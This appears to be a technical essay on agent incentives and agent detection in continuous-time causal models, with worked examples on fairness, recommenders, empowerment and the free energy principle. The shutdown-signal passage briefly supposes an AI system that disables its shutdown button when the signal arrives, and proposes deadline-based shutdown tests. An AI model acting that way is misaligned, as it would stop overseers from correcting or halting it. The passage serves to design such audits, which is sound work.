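Suppose an investor watches a stock price continuously. The price has noise of strength 1 and a constant drift drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the safe asset pays no interest. In a new calculation, knowing the drift in advance is worth ½ ln(1 + T) over a period T, or 0.35 for T = 1 and 1.20 for T = 10. Knowing the size of the noise in advance is worth nothing, because the investor can learn it immediately from the price record. More generally, in Ankirchner and colleagues' framework, extra information can change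 the drift that an observer attributes to a price but not the size of its fluctuations.

The graph doesn't show this difference between the drift and the noise strength, since both have arrows into the price. With sampled data, a sensor for the noise strength may have some value, but that value falls to zero as the samples get closer together. Deriving this limit requires the equations.

The record determines σ² but not the sign of σ. A Brownian motion multiplied by −1 is still a Brownian motion, so the sign has no effect on the distribution of X. But the sign does matter for response incentives, because their definition compares what happens in two worlds with the same noise.

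### Responses that have probability zero

In the discrete theory, there is a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention do(X = x) makes the decision D_x differ from D for some setting of the noise.

"Some setting" doesn't work in continuous time. Boeken and Mooij's solutions are unique only up to events of probability zero. One can change D_x on such an event and still have a valid solution, so a policy that ignores X completely can be made to count as responding. The condition has to become

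P(D_x ≠ D) > 0,

where D is the whole path of actions. If actions matter only through their effect on drifts, the two paths should also differ for a positive length of time. In a finite model where every noise setting has positive probability, the new condition agrees with the old one.

The formal definition of counterfactual fairness needs the same repair. It covers only contexts with positive probability, and no context has positive probability when the record is continuous, so every policy would count as fair. The requirement should instead apply to almost every context.

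### The same noise in two worlds

A deeper problem is that D_x and D describe two courses of events with the same noise, and only one of them ever happens. A new example shows what this leaves open. Let θ be 0 or 1, and compare the models

dX = θ dt + dW

dX = θ dt + s(θ) dW, with s(0) = 1 and s(1) = −1.

In both models, X is a Brownian motion with drift θ. They make the same predictions about everything one could observe, with or without an intervention on θ. Suppose θ was 0 and X rose from 0 to 0.3 in one day. If θ had been 1, X would have reached 1.3 in the first model and 0.7 in the second. Switching θ from 0 to 1 raises X by exactly 1 for everyone in the first model, whereas in the second it raises X by 1 on average but lowers it for 31% of people.

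Sokol and Hansen's identification result doesn't help, because it covers only distributions. Requiring smooth equations doesn't help either. If W₁ and W₂ are independent noise sources, the noise term cos(πθ) dW₁ + sin(πθ) dW₂ varies smoothly with θ and has the same strength for every θ, but it changes from dW₁ to −dW₁ as θ goes from 0 to 1.

The ambiguity can affect whether there is a response incentive. For example, consider versions of both models without drift, in which a lender profits only from approving applicants whose score X ends the day above 0. In the first model, where dX = dW, the attribute θ doesn't influence the score, so there is no response incentive on θ. In the second, where dX = s(θ) dW, changing θ would reverse the score's path and therefore every decision. Every optimal policy in the second model then responds to θ and is counterfactually unfair, even though no experiment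 can distinguish the two models.

Discrete models have the same defect. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which studies AI systems that predict the results of actions, gives an example where the outcome is U under one action, with U uniform between 0 and 1, and either U or 1 − U under another. Both versions give the same distribution for each action but different counterfactuals. In the example in *TACC* (2026), a bank sorts applicants into risk tiers and offers them loan products. Once a fitted model has to match given observational and interventional distributions, the choice of noise changes only the counterfactuals. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), citing the statistician Philip Dawid, explains that nobody can observe the noise under two different interventions at once, so claims about how the noise under one relates to the noise under the other are untestable in principle.

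### Assumptions that settle the matter

*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tests whether language-model-style networks can reason about hypothetical cases. It uses stochastic differential equations with constant noise strength and, by assumption, copies the noise from the observed sequence to the hypothetical one.

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a physical reason why counterfactual outcomes can often be estimated by correcting observed ones. In its main example, a boat is steered along a heading while a hidden current pushes it. To estimate where another heading would have taken the boat, the method adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings to the boat's actual final position. This is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance simply add up. If they act as separate forces in a smooth system, each affects the other's influence only by changing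 the boat's position first. Over a short time h, the squared error is then at most of order h², relative to the variance that the disturbance causes. On four simulated systems, the method raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

The reversed-noise model violates this assumption. Copying the noise with its original sign gives an error with four times the variance of the outcome for any time step h, however short, so ignoring the observed outcome would be better.

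Data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. If content makes opinions more volatile, as in dO = −O dt + (1 + A) dW, the spread of outcomes changes with the action, which shows that content and noise interact. But an equal spread doesn't show that they act separately, because reversing the noise leaves the spread unchanged. An engineer who knows how the disturbance enters the system can justify the assumption for a boat, but it is much harder to justify for a person's opinions or credit score.

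A modeller can also state the link between the two worlds explicitly. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) lets the modeller choose this link separately from the causal graph and test several choices without fitting a new model each time. An auditor could then check whether a response incentive is present under all plausible choices.

### A version that experiments can check

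The alternative definition of a response uses no counterfactuals. A policy responds to X if two interventions on X lead to different distributions of the action path, and a response incentive is present if every optimal policy responds to X. An experimenter can estimate both distributions by assigning the interventions at random. The definition gives the same result for any two models with the same interventional distributions, and events of probability zero don't affect that result.

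The graph also supports this version directly, because Boeken and Mooij's theorem shows that the actions cannot respond to X if no directed path leads from X to them.

A positive result under the interventional version implies a positive result under the same-noise version. If two interventions give different distributions of actions, then at least one of them must change the action with positive probability, however one links the worlds. The reverse isn't true, so the interventional version misses some cases that are positive under the same-noise version.

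The loss is serious for fairness. Suppose a lender would approve a share p of applicants if all had one value of the attribute and a share q if all had the other. The share of applicants whose approval depends on the attribute is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

| Approved under one value | Approved under the other | Share whose decision depends on the attribute |
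|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% to 80% |
| 98% | 98% | 0% to 4% |

In the first row, there is no response under the interventional version, although the attribute could determine everyone's decision. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in the discrete theory, if there is no response incentive on the attribute, some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. The interventional version doesn't guarantee this, although a response incentive still implies unfairness. Comparing applicants who were alike before the attribute could affect them narrows the range if their decisions are nearly certain, as in the last row. When the outcome remains uncertain, this comparison can't rule out the kind of reversal in the example.

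For a shutdown signal, the loss is usually smaller. *Agent Incentives* mentions that designers may want an AI system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. If the system always stops when someone presses the button and never stops otherwise, the two distributions determine the result on every occasion, and both versions agree. If it instead stops within a minute on 90% of occasions with the signal and on 10% without it, the signal makes a difference on 80% to 100% of occasions, possibly including up to 10% on which it prevents a stop that would otherwise have happened. An investigator can't tell from these figures whether the signal caused the stop in a particular incident. The same-noise version would settle that if its assumptions were known to be right.

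Neither version guarantees a response if the signal has zero probability in the environment for which the policy is optimal. Expected utility then doesn't depend on what the policy does after the signal, so some optimal policy ignores it. The signal must have a positive probability of occurring at some point during the period, but its probability at any particular instant can be zero.

A response incentive also doesn't specify what the response is or how soon it comes. A system that disables the button when it receives the signal is also responding to it. So is a system that stops after an exponentially distributed delay averaging one hour, though it has only a 1.7% chance of stopping within a minute. For a shutdown test, the auditor should set a deadline and measure the probability that the system stops by then, with and without the signal.

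## Testing for an agent when rules and states change together

Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent identifies decisions and utilities by experiment. The experimenter must change a variable's rule separately from its value, but in a continuous-time history it is often unclear what counts as the rule and what counts as the value.

### The procedure in discrete time

The experimenter lists the ordinary variables and pairs each with a mechanism variable, which stands for its rule. To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every other variable of both kinds, changes W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does under at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to V. This method, called *leave-one-out* causal discovery, gives the right graph even when there are loops, because fixing the other variables blocks every indirect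 path from W to V.

The procedure can require many experiments. In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, because the number of pairs grows that way. In the worst case, though, the experimenter has to try every combination of settings for the other variables. The mouse example has six entries (three variables and three rules). If each entry had only two settings, the mouse example would need 192 experiments, and a list of 20 entries would need about 10 million.

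An arrow between two rules shows that one adapts to the other, but not why. To find out, the experimenter uses a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable ignores its ordinary causes. Because this changes a rule and not just a value, an agent has a chance to learn of it. An arrow from the rule of W to the rule of V is *terminal* if

1. V's rule still responds to W's rule after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects, and
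2. V's rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it affects.

The first condition identifies what a system values for its own sake. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule is not terminal. The second condition checks that V adapts because of its consequences. If the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, moving the cheese gives it no reason to choose differently.

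The last step is to read the labels off the graph. A variable is a decision if its rule has an incoming terminal arrow and a utility if its rule has an outgoing one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions.

1. Each group of decisions and utilities connected by directed paths belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
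2. Whatever rules the experimenter installs, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation.
3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption fails in some ordinary cases. If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. If two players each affect only the other's utility, the procedure can miss one of them.

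Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds any decision whose utility, or a step leading to it, is on the list. That step must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change which policy is best in a way the agent can respond to. But the procedure may then also label non-decisions as decisions.

### What an unbroken history takes away

In a comment on the same post, Ryan Carey objected that the method works well once someone has divided the variables into rules and values, but that a physical system comes with no such division. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, answered that a repeated game has a natural division between what holds in every round and what happens in a single round.

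A feed that has run continuously since launch has no rounds. The only remaining distinction between rules and states is that the feed's weights may change more slowly than the user's opinion.

Physicists who study learning particles explicitly assume this difference in speed. In *Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter* (2025), each particle has a memory that averages out noise and a policy learned from others. Learning must be slow enough for the memory to settle as it would under a fixed policy. *Collective adaptation to time-dependent targets for active Brownian particles* (2026) uses the same ordering, with fast physical motion, slower memory and still slower policy changes. The fast variables then average out, and the reward depends only on the policy.

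*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) reports that when memory and learning have overlapping speeds, learning shows two timescales instead of one. The shorter timescale reflects the initial contents of the particles' memory. In some simulations, the course of learning also varied widely from run to run.

There is no sharp cutoff for how much slower than the state a rule has to be. In a new calculation, a state recovers from a brief disturbance at a rate of 1 per day, and a rule follows the state at its own rate. The table compares the largest effect of the brief disturbance on the rule with the final effect of a lasting disturbance of the same size.

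| Speed of the rule relative to the state | Effect of a brief disturbance, compared with a lasting one |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% |
| One tenth | 8% |
| Equal | 37% |

Changing a value and changing a rule are different experiments in the first row, because briefly disturbing the state hardly affects the rule, but the two experiments are hard to tell apart in the last row.

Engineers sometimes build the separation between states and rules into a system. The world model in *ε-WM* (2026), a program that predicts how its surroundings will respond, has a fast internal state with a half-life of about three steps and a slow one that persists. A passing disturbance should mainly affect the fast state, while a lasting change should also affect the slow one. An experimenter testing a system that somebody else built has to discover how it separates states from rules.

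### The adaptation window

Suppose a recommender's rule is the share of favourable posts it shows, and each day the rule closes 1% of the gap to the best share. An experimenter changes how users react, which moves the best share from 0.2 to 0.8. After t days the rule has moved a fraction 1 − e^(−0.01t) of the way to the new best share.

| Days after the change | Fraction of the full change | Share of favourable posts |
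|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.206 |
| 10.5 | 10% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.58 |

If the experimenter counts only changes of at least 10%, any test shorter than 10.5 days misses this agent. A more sensitive test needs more data. Distinguishing 0.206 from 0.2 by two standard errors takes about 18,000 posts, compared with about 180 to distinguish 0.26 from 0.2.

*RGMem* (2025) derives the same kind of delay for the memory of language-model assistants. When a user's underlying trait changes, a fast variable moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the new value at each step, and a slow profile changes later. An auditor who tested such an assistant soon after the change would see the fast variable adapt but not the profile.

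Short experiments have the same problem, however long the auditor watches afterwards. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system adapts to people overriding its actions. Kenton and colleagues represent such adaptation by an arrow from the rule for overrides to the system's decision rule. If the auditor introduces a new override rule and removes it after a week, a system that adapts at 1% a day shows at most 7% of the full change.

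A very long test has the opposite problem, because it includes adaptation by whoever made the system. The thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. If its makers would improve the design gradually, closing the gap with a time constant of five years, they would reach the 10% threshold after about six months, so a one-week test would find no agent but a one-year test that included the makers would find one.

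The same applies to a frozen policy and its training process. Kenton and colleagues emphasize that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Everitt extends this to the spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Everitt also hopes to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, as a person can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

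The word "frozen" is ambiguous for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt. Its weights stay fixed, but its answers to the same request may change within minutes. Its rule never adapts if we define the rule as the fixed function from whole conversations to answers, but adapts quickly if we define it as how the model currently answers a given request.

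### Mistaking a means for an end

An observer can wait long enough to see a system adapt and still fail to identify its goal. In another new example, a recommender replans every day, so it responds within a day when users start clicking differently. It values clicks only because they bring in revenue, but it learns how much revenue a click brings more slowly, at 1% a day.

To find out whether clicks are a means or an end, the experimenter cuts the link from clicks to revenue. Ten days later, the recommender still values clicks at 90% of their earlier level. It still responds to changes in how users click, so clicks meet the first condition for a terminal arrow, and the procedure labels them a utility. The experimenter would have to wait about 230 days after the cut for this response to fall below a 10% threshold.

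Testing the second condition requires a similar wait. A system may keep adapting its actions until it learns that they no longer matter, and the experimenter would then mistake a real decision for something else. Neither problem arises in the discrete theory, which assumes that every agent has adapted fully before the experimenter measures anything.

### A weight that passes as an agent

Some systems that nobody would ordinarily call agents also adapt. In this new example, a weight slides on a track between a near wall at position 0 and a far wall at position 1. One spring pulls it towards the near wall, and a second spring, attached by a hook, pulls it towards the far wall. Each spring pulls in proportion to the weight's distance from that spring's wall, and friction brings the weight to rest. If both springs have stiffness 1, the weight rests at 0.5. Raising the far spring's stiffness to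 3 moves the weight to 0.75, where the two pulls balance again.

Suppose a modeller treats the resting position as the weight's rule and its momentary position as its value. The modeller draws

weight → hook → energy stored in the far spring

and treats the spring's stiffness as the rule for the energy. The procedure then gives these results.

- The resting position responds to the stiffness. The energy has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the first condition holds.
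- If someone fastens the hook to the track, the weight rests at 0 whatever the far spring's stiffness. With the link cut, it no longer responds, so the second condition holds too.
- If the far spring stores no energy wherever the hook is, it doesn't pull, and the weight no longer responds to how the hook moves. The hook is therefore only a means.

This is the same pattern as for the mouse, so the procedure labels the weight a decision and the stored energy a utility. The weight even appears to minimise the total energy in the two springs, because it comes to rest where that energy is lowest.

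Kenton and colleagues could point out that their theorem doesn't cover this case, because its fourth assumption is that only decisions have rules with incoming terminal arrows. They could also point out that this assumption is a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that the rules for different variables don't depend on each other. But a balance of forces determines the weight's resting position, so that position depends on the properties of everything attached to the weight. The assumption keeps the theorem correct, but it doesn't help someone who is trying to find out whether there is an agent, because checking it requires knowing which variables are decisions.

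Their other reply would be that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. If the modeller makes the stiffness and the resting position ordinary variables, the graph is stiffness → position. No rule adapts to another, so there is no agent. This is consistent, but it makes the result depend partly on a choice that the experiments don't settle. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand and that the result is only a yes or a no. MacDermott and Everitt worked on both that paper and the original procedure.

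A wider range of experiments would distinguish the weight from an ideal agent. Suppose the experimenter replaces the far spring with a device that gives the total energy a shallow dip near 0.3 and a deeper one near 0.9. A weight that starts near 0.3 stays there, whereas an agent that satisfied the second assumption would move to 0.9. But many machine learning systems improve by small steps and can get stuck in the same way, so a test that rules out the weight for this reason could also rule out those systems.

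### Deriving the agent from its learning process

A modeller can include the learning process itself instead of assuming that a rule has adapted. Ånestrand (2024) does this in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* by adding *update arrows*, which run from ordinary variables to rules. These arrows are allowed only if the influence on the rule continues at every later step. If an event affects behaviour only once, the modeller draws an arrow to the behaviour instead.

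Ånestrand then removes the time steps by *temporal abstraction*. The abstracted model keeps only outcomes in which the rules have stopped changing and the ordinary variables have a stable distribution. An arrow from one rule to another now means that the first helps determine where the second can settle. The model may also need a hidden variable to stand in for history, because if today's state depends on yesterday's, leaving out yesterday would lose correlations between today's variables.

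The thesis applies this to the kind of bandit algorithm Kenton and colleagues used. In the learning model, each choice and its reward update the next choice's rule. After abstraction, this becomes a single arrow from the reward's rule to the choice's rule, which is the arrow Kenton and colleagues' procedure checks for. The algorithm must be designed to settle on the best option. Ånestrand suggests tracking a confidence level for the option it currently ranks highest, and lowering that level whenever a reward contradicts the algorithm's prediction. The best policy is then the only stable result.

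A second example is an *actor-critic* system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor uses those predictions to choose. If the critic's rule is fixed, a change in how actions affect the world doesn't change the actor's rule. The procedure finds two agents, and neither necessarily appears to be trying to influence the world when examined alone. If the modeller leaves the critic out of the list, the procedure finds one agent, which has a control incentive on both the state and the reward.

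Ånestrand uses a different actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor and critic both learn from a measure of how far the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate. The actor learns to make this excess large, and the critic learns to bring it close to zero. Every rule in the system affects the excess, so after abstraction the actor's and critic's rules each have arrows from all the other rules. The graph therefore depends on the details of the learning algorithm. In the forum discussion, Kenton expects that the number of agents depends on how finely one describes a system, but that whether there is any agency usually doesn't.

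### Settling is not enough

Ånestrand emphasises that a rule can settle without adapting to anything. The thesis's main example is a program that chooses between 0 and 1. It raises the probability of the choice it just made by 0.05 after a success and lowers it by 0.05 after a failure. It stops adjusting when the probability reaches 0 or 1.

At one setting, the choice has no effect on success. A new calculation shows that when either choice succeeds 25% of the time, the program still settles on always choosing 0 or always choosing 1, with equal probability, after about 1,500 tries on average. Two runs with identical setups therefore end with opposite rules half the time. An experimenter who changed something irrelevant between two single runs could easily mistake the difference for adaptation. Kenton and colleagues' third assumption excludes such unmotivated switches, but with a real learner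 the experimenter has to compare many runs.

In other systems, the rule never settles. If users' changing tastes raise the best share of favourable posts by 0.001 a day, the recommender that closes 1% of its gap each day stays about 0.1 behind. It keeps adapting but never reaches the state that temporal abstraction describes. Ånestrand notes that people don't reach an equilibrium either and suggests the model is still useful as an approximation when a system changes slowly.

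Ånestrand argues that something is less of an agent if its behaviour never adapts, or if it changes too much from one step to the next. Someone who constantly changes their mind is easier to model as part of the environment. The second limit is debatable, because a person can have a good reason to change a policy after a single event. Ånestrand's treatment of memory could accommodate such cases. If memory is an ordinary variable, a person can respond to new information at once while their rule for using memory changes only slowly. But memory keeps accumulating, so it has no stable distribution, and the abstraction still doesn't strictly apply.

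The thesis doesn't cover continuous-time Markov chains or establish which variables should count as rules. If a system contains two learners, the modeller may find outcomes in which both have settled. Treating one learner's rule as an ordinary variable can reveal further outcomes in which only the other learner has settled, so the modeller may count one agent or two in the same system, depending on that choice.

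### Choosing the variables

The choice of variables also affects who counts as the agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If all three are included as variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. The blueprint is still a decision when correctness is left out, but it is then aimed at producing a certain kind of thermometer. Each description makes sense, but an auditor looking for the responsible party would get different answers depending on which variables were included.

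The test is harder to apply to agents that move. Suppose a simulated world has one variable for each place, recording what is there. As a mouse walks through this world, it appears in one variable after another, so no single variable corresponds to it. Moving a piece of cheese changes which places the mouse visits, and the test could label the variable for every place along its route a decision. A variable for the mouse's position would avoid this, but the modeller can define it only after recognising the mouse as one thing. The experimenter also has to know which physical changes would set that variable without changing anything else.

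Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that an experimenter can measure and set, and whose values never rule each other out. The last requirement is easy to violate in continuous time. For example, the path of a user's opinion over time determines the speed at which it changes, wherever that speed is defined, so an experimenter can't hold the opinion at 0.5 and also make it rise. If both the opinion and its speed are included as variables, leave-one-out discovery requires experiments that nobody could carry out.

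### A test with its timescales stated

The following version of the test is a new proposal based on the original two conditions. The experimenter first lists the variables, decides whether the system includes its designers or training process, and specifies four quantities:

- s, the time ordinary variables need to recover from a brief disturbance;
- T, how long a changed rule stays in place before the measurement, which should be much longer than s;
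- c, how long to wait after cutting a link;
- θ, the smallest change in behaviour that counts.

To measure a rule, the experimenter briefly presents the system with a standard set of inputs and records how it responds. This should take much less time than T, so that the rule hardly changes during the measurement. V is then a decision aimed at W, on the timescale T, if

1. changing W's rule for a time T changes V's responses by at least θ, compared with otherwise identical runs without the change;
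2. this remains true if the experimenter cut W off from its effects a time c earlier; and
3. it is no longer true if the experimenter instead cut V off from its effects a time c earlier.

For the mouse, T and c cover enough rounds for it to learn, and the test gives the original answer. For the recommender that adapts at 1% a day, the test finds an agent at θ = 10% if T is at least 10.5 days. The experimenter chooses T, so a single yes or no would still be arbitrary. The experimenter should repeat the test for several values of T and report how the response grows with T. For this recommender, the curve gives the time constant of 100 days, which is a property of the system.

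The comparison runs are hard to do in practice. A platform may have a million users but only one shared ranking rule, which leaves only one system to test. Switching a change on and off in that system means waiting for the rule to return to its earlier state. Training separate copies is easier, and Kenton and colleagues expect their method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. However, copies tested on simulated users show only how the system adapts to the simulation.

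The weight between two springs still passes this test, so it helps to also restore W's old rule and measure how long the new behaviour lasts. The slow recommender keeps 90% of its change after 10.5 days. If the weight settles at a rate per second equal to the sum of the two stiffnesses, it loses more than 99% of its change within three seconds of the far spring's return to stiffness 1. The experimenter could therefore require the change to last much longer than s.

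This requirement would exclude the weight, but also a planner that notices the restored rule and immediately changes its plan. A weight in very thick syrup, which takes months to settle, would meet the requirement. The measurement distinguishes adaptation that a system retains from adaptation it makes afresh each time, and neither kind is unique to agents. To separate the planner from the weight, the experimenter would need to change W's rule in ways that reward looking beyond the nearest improvement, for example by using the energy with two dips.

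## Measures of agency and influence made for dynamical systems

The definitions above were first written for finite diagrams and had to be adapted to continuous time. Information theorists, physicists and control engineers have their own measures of influence and agency. Many of these were made for systems that change over time, so they might do better on the four tests: having a definite value, not giving every system the same result, not depending on an arbitrary time step, and agreeing with the discrete definitions where both apply.

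### Influence as better prediction

*Transfer entropy* measures how much the past of one process, Y, helps to predict another, X. It is the average of

ln [ P(next X | pasts of X and Y) / P(next X | past of X) ].

Transfer entropy is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. It is an amount per time step, so to get a rate in continuous time, Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2016), in *Transfer entropy in continuous time*, divide it by the length of the step and let the step shrink to zero. For events such as clicks, each event contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the rate predicted with Y's record to the rate predicted without it, and the waiting time between events contributes continuously.

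In the pinned-post example from the discussion of local independence, an observer who sees only the clicks predicts 2.5 per hour after an hour without any. An observer who also sees whether the post is up predicts 3 if it is and 2 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. If the post is up, a click adds ln(3/2.5) = 0.18 nats, while waiting without a click subtracts 0.5 nats per hour. Averaged over both cases, the transfer entropy from post to clicks is 0.05 nats per hour at that moment.

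The rate removes the arbitrary time step. Spinney and colleagues argue that dividing time into bins creates a trade-off, because wide bins hide any interaction faster than the bin, while narrow bins split the relevant history into too many bins to estimate from data.

However, they state that transfer entropy measures prediction, not causal effect, so it can show influence where there is none and miss influence that exists. If hidden breaking news drives both posts and clicks, transfer entropy shows the same false link from posts to clicks as local independence graphs do. Missing real influence is the worse error for incentive analysis. The optimal recommender in the original example never varies its content, so the record of its content predicts nothing and the transfer entropy from content to opinion is zero, even though the recommender has a control incentive on the opinion.

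Transfer entropy also behaves oddly when there is little noise. Suppose the content fluctuates as dA = −A dt + dW_A and the opinion follows it as dO = (A − O) dt + σ dW_O. A new calculation gives a transfer entropy rate of ½(√(1 + 1/σ²) − 1), which is 0.21 nats per day for σ = 1, 4.5 for σ = 0.1 and 49.5 for σ = 0.01. At σ = 0 it drops to zero, for the same reason that local independence misses influence in a world without noise. Leaving a tiny noise term out of the model would therefore change the result from very strong influence to none.

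### Influence as the capacity to make a difference

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the input and a later state is the output. Empowerment is the channel's capacity:

max I(actions; later state | current state),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of action sequences. MacDermott and colleagues list channel capacity among the possible measures of an agent's influence.

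The maximum makes empowerment a causal measure. It depends on what the actions could do if someone varied them freely, not on the agent's usual policy. A recommender that always shows the same content can therefore still have high empowerment over opinions. Breaking news that affects both posts and opinions can't create empowerment if the posts have no effect on opinions.

For the mouse on the ice, a new calculation gives an empowerment of 0.13 nats over its position and zero over the cheese, which matches the results for control incentives. But if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a blind mouse gains nothing by moving, and its control incentive disappears. Its empowerment is still 0.13 nats, because the definition doesn't depend on utility. So empowerment fails the fourth test as a measure of incentives, although it measures the influence available to an agent.

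In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) examine this gap for an AI assistant meant to keep a person powerful. They prove that empowerment sets an upper limit on how much a course of events can reveal about the person's goal, while the person's ability to attain goals sets a lower limit. High empowerment guarantees neither that events reveal much about the goal nor that the person can attain it. An assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer an interface that gives the person endless control over irrelevant details to one that lets them reach every goal they might have. In simulated random environments, the measures agreed on the best state about half the time. The proofs are for finitely many states and discrete time steps.

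An agent may also need to influence what it observes. According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), if sensors are fully informative only under certain conditions, and those conditions don't arise without intervention, an agent that eventually removes all its uncertainty must be able to influence those conditions. The paper calls this ability *interface empowerment*.

### Empowerment over short and long times

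Suppose a recommender holds its content at one level for h days, and empowerment measures the effect on the user's opinion at the end. The average squared deviation of the content from its usual level (its *power*) is at most 1, and the opinion has noise of strength 0.5. In a new calculation that ignores the opinion's tendency to drift back, the content contributes a variance of h² and the noise contributes 0.25h, so the empowerment is ½ ln(1 + 4h).

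| Time held, h | Empowerment, nats | Empowerment divided by h, nats per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 days | 0.17 | 1.68 |
| 0.01 days | 0.020 | 1.96 |

Like the control incentive, empowerment approaches zero as the action's duration h approaches zero, and dividing by h again gives a finite rate, which is 2 nats a day in this example. Without noise, however, empowerment is infinite for every h, because the agent could encode unlimited information in the exact value of the opinion.

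Empowerment also depends on how actions are limited. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, limit the total power over the period, so a shorter action can be stronger. Under that limit, the example has an empowerment of 0.80 nats for every h. But content held for 0.01 days would have to deviate ten times as far as content held for a day, which no real feed could do. As with the value of control, the limits have to come from facts about the system.

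The 2017 paper gives a method for computing empowerment in linear systems with noisy sensors. It also finds that lengthening the control signal eventually adds almost nothing, because the effects of early actions fade. The same happens in the recommender once the opinion's usual drift, A − O, is restored. Holding the content for one day then gives 0.77 nats, three days give 1.05, and no duration gives more than 1.10. The system's speed therefore suggests a horizon, which the modeller would otherwise have to choose.

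For systems without noise, *C-STEP* (Daudt and Redder, 2026) replaces capacity with the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach within a set time. Using this to reward a simulated drone for staying where it had room to manoeuvre raised its success rate from 82% to 99% and its average time to clear the obstacle from 6.6 to 7.6 seconds. The logarithm works for comparing states of the same machine, but it doesn't measure an amount of influence. Its value depends on the scale used for the state. If content can range from 0 to 1, an hour of it can move an opinion over a range of 0.041, which gives −3.2, but measuring opinions from 0 to 100 gives 1.4. If the state includes even one variable that the agent can't affect, the volume is zero and its logarithm is −∞, whatever else the agent controls.

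*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains where empowerment is high. When actions are weak and noise is Gaussian, empowerment depends on how sensitive the later state is to each action. A closely related quantity is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories of a system separate. A simulated controller that always moved towards higher empowerment, looking only half a second ahead, swung a pendulum upright in about 13 seconds and balanced it there, with no reward for doing so. The upright position is unstable, so small pushes lead to very different futures. The estimate of empowerment converged to a definite value as the time step shrank, so it passes the third test in this system.

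### Agency as a boundary

Neither transfer entropy nor empowerment shows where an agent ends and its environment begins. MacDermott and colleagues count separation from the environment as a dimension of agency, citing a cell wall, skin and the encryption of internal emails as examples. The *free energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from such a boundary.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) divides a noisy system into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which external states affect internal ones, and active states, through which internal states affect external ones. Given the blanket's current state, internal and external states are independent. In a recommender, the learned weights might be internal and the user's opinion external, with clicks as the sensory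 states and content as the active states.

The theory also assumes a steady state, meaning that the probability distribution over the system's states no longer changes. Each blanket state then corresponds to an average internal state and a distribution over external states. One can read the average internal state as encoding a belief about the external states. According to the principle, internal and active states change as if to reduce *variational free energy*, a measure of how badly this belief fits the sensory states.

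In the chain A → O → C, content affects clicks only through the opinion, but the current opinion alone is not a blanket between them. A new calculation using the earlier equations, with equally strong noise in all three variables, gives a steady-state correlation of −0.04 between content and clicks once the current opinion is known. If only the content is noisy, the correlation is −0.58. For a given current opinion, more favourable content suggests that the opinion has been rising, so it was lower in the recent past, and clicks still reflect that lower level. As with sampled data, content and clicks are independent only given the opinion's whole path.

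The blanket is exact if neighbouring variables influence each other equally strongly, all three variables have equal noise, and A and C have no direct link. But content and opinions don't usually influence each other equally strongly.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the free energy principle give non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket. They also showed that a central step, rewriting the equations of motion, needs assumptions that the original argument didn't state, and gave counterexamples to that argument's main lemma. They concluded that the interpretation as Bayesian inference wasn't sufficiently justified, though the general idea might still be worth pursuing. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these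 observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They focused on systems with few direct connections and on the difference between exact and approximate inference.

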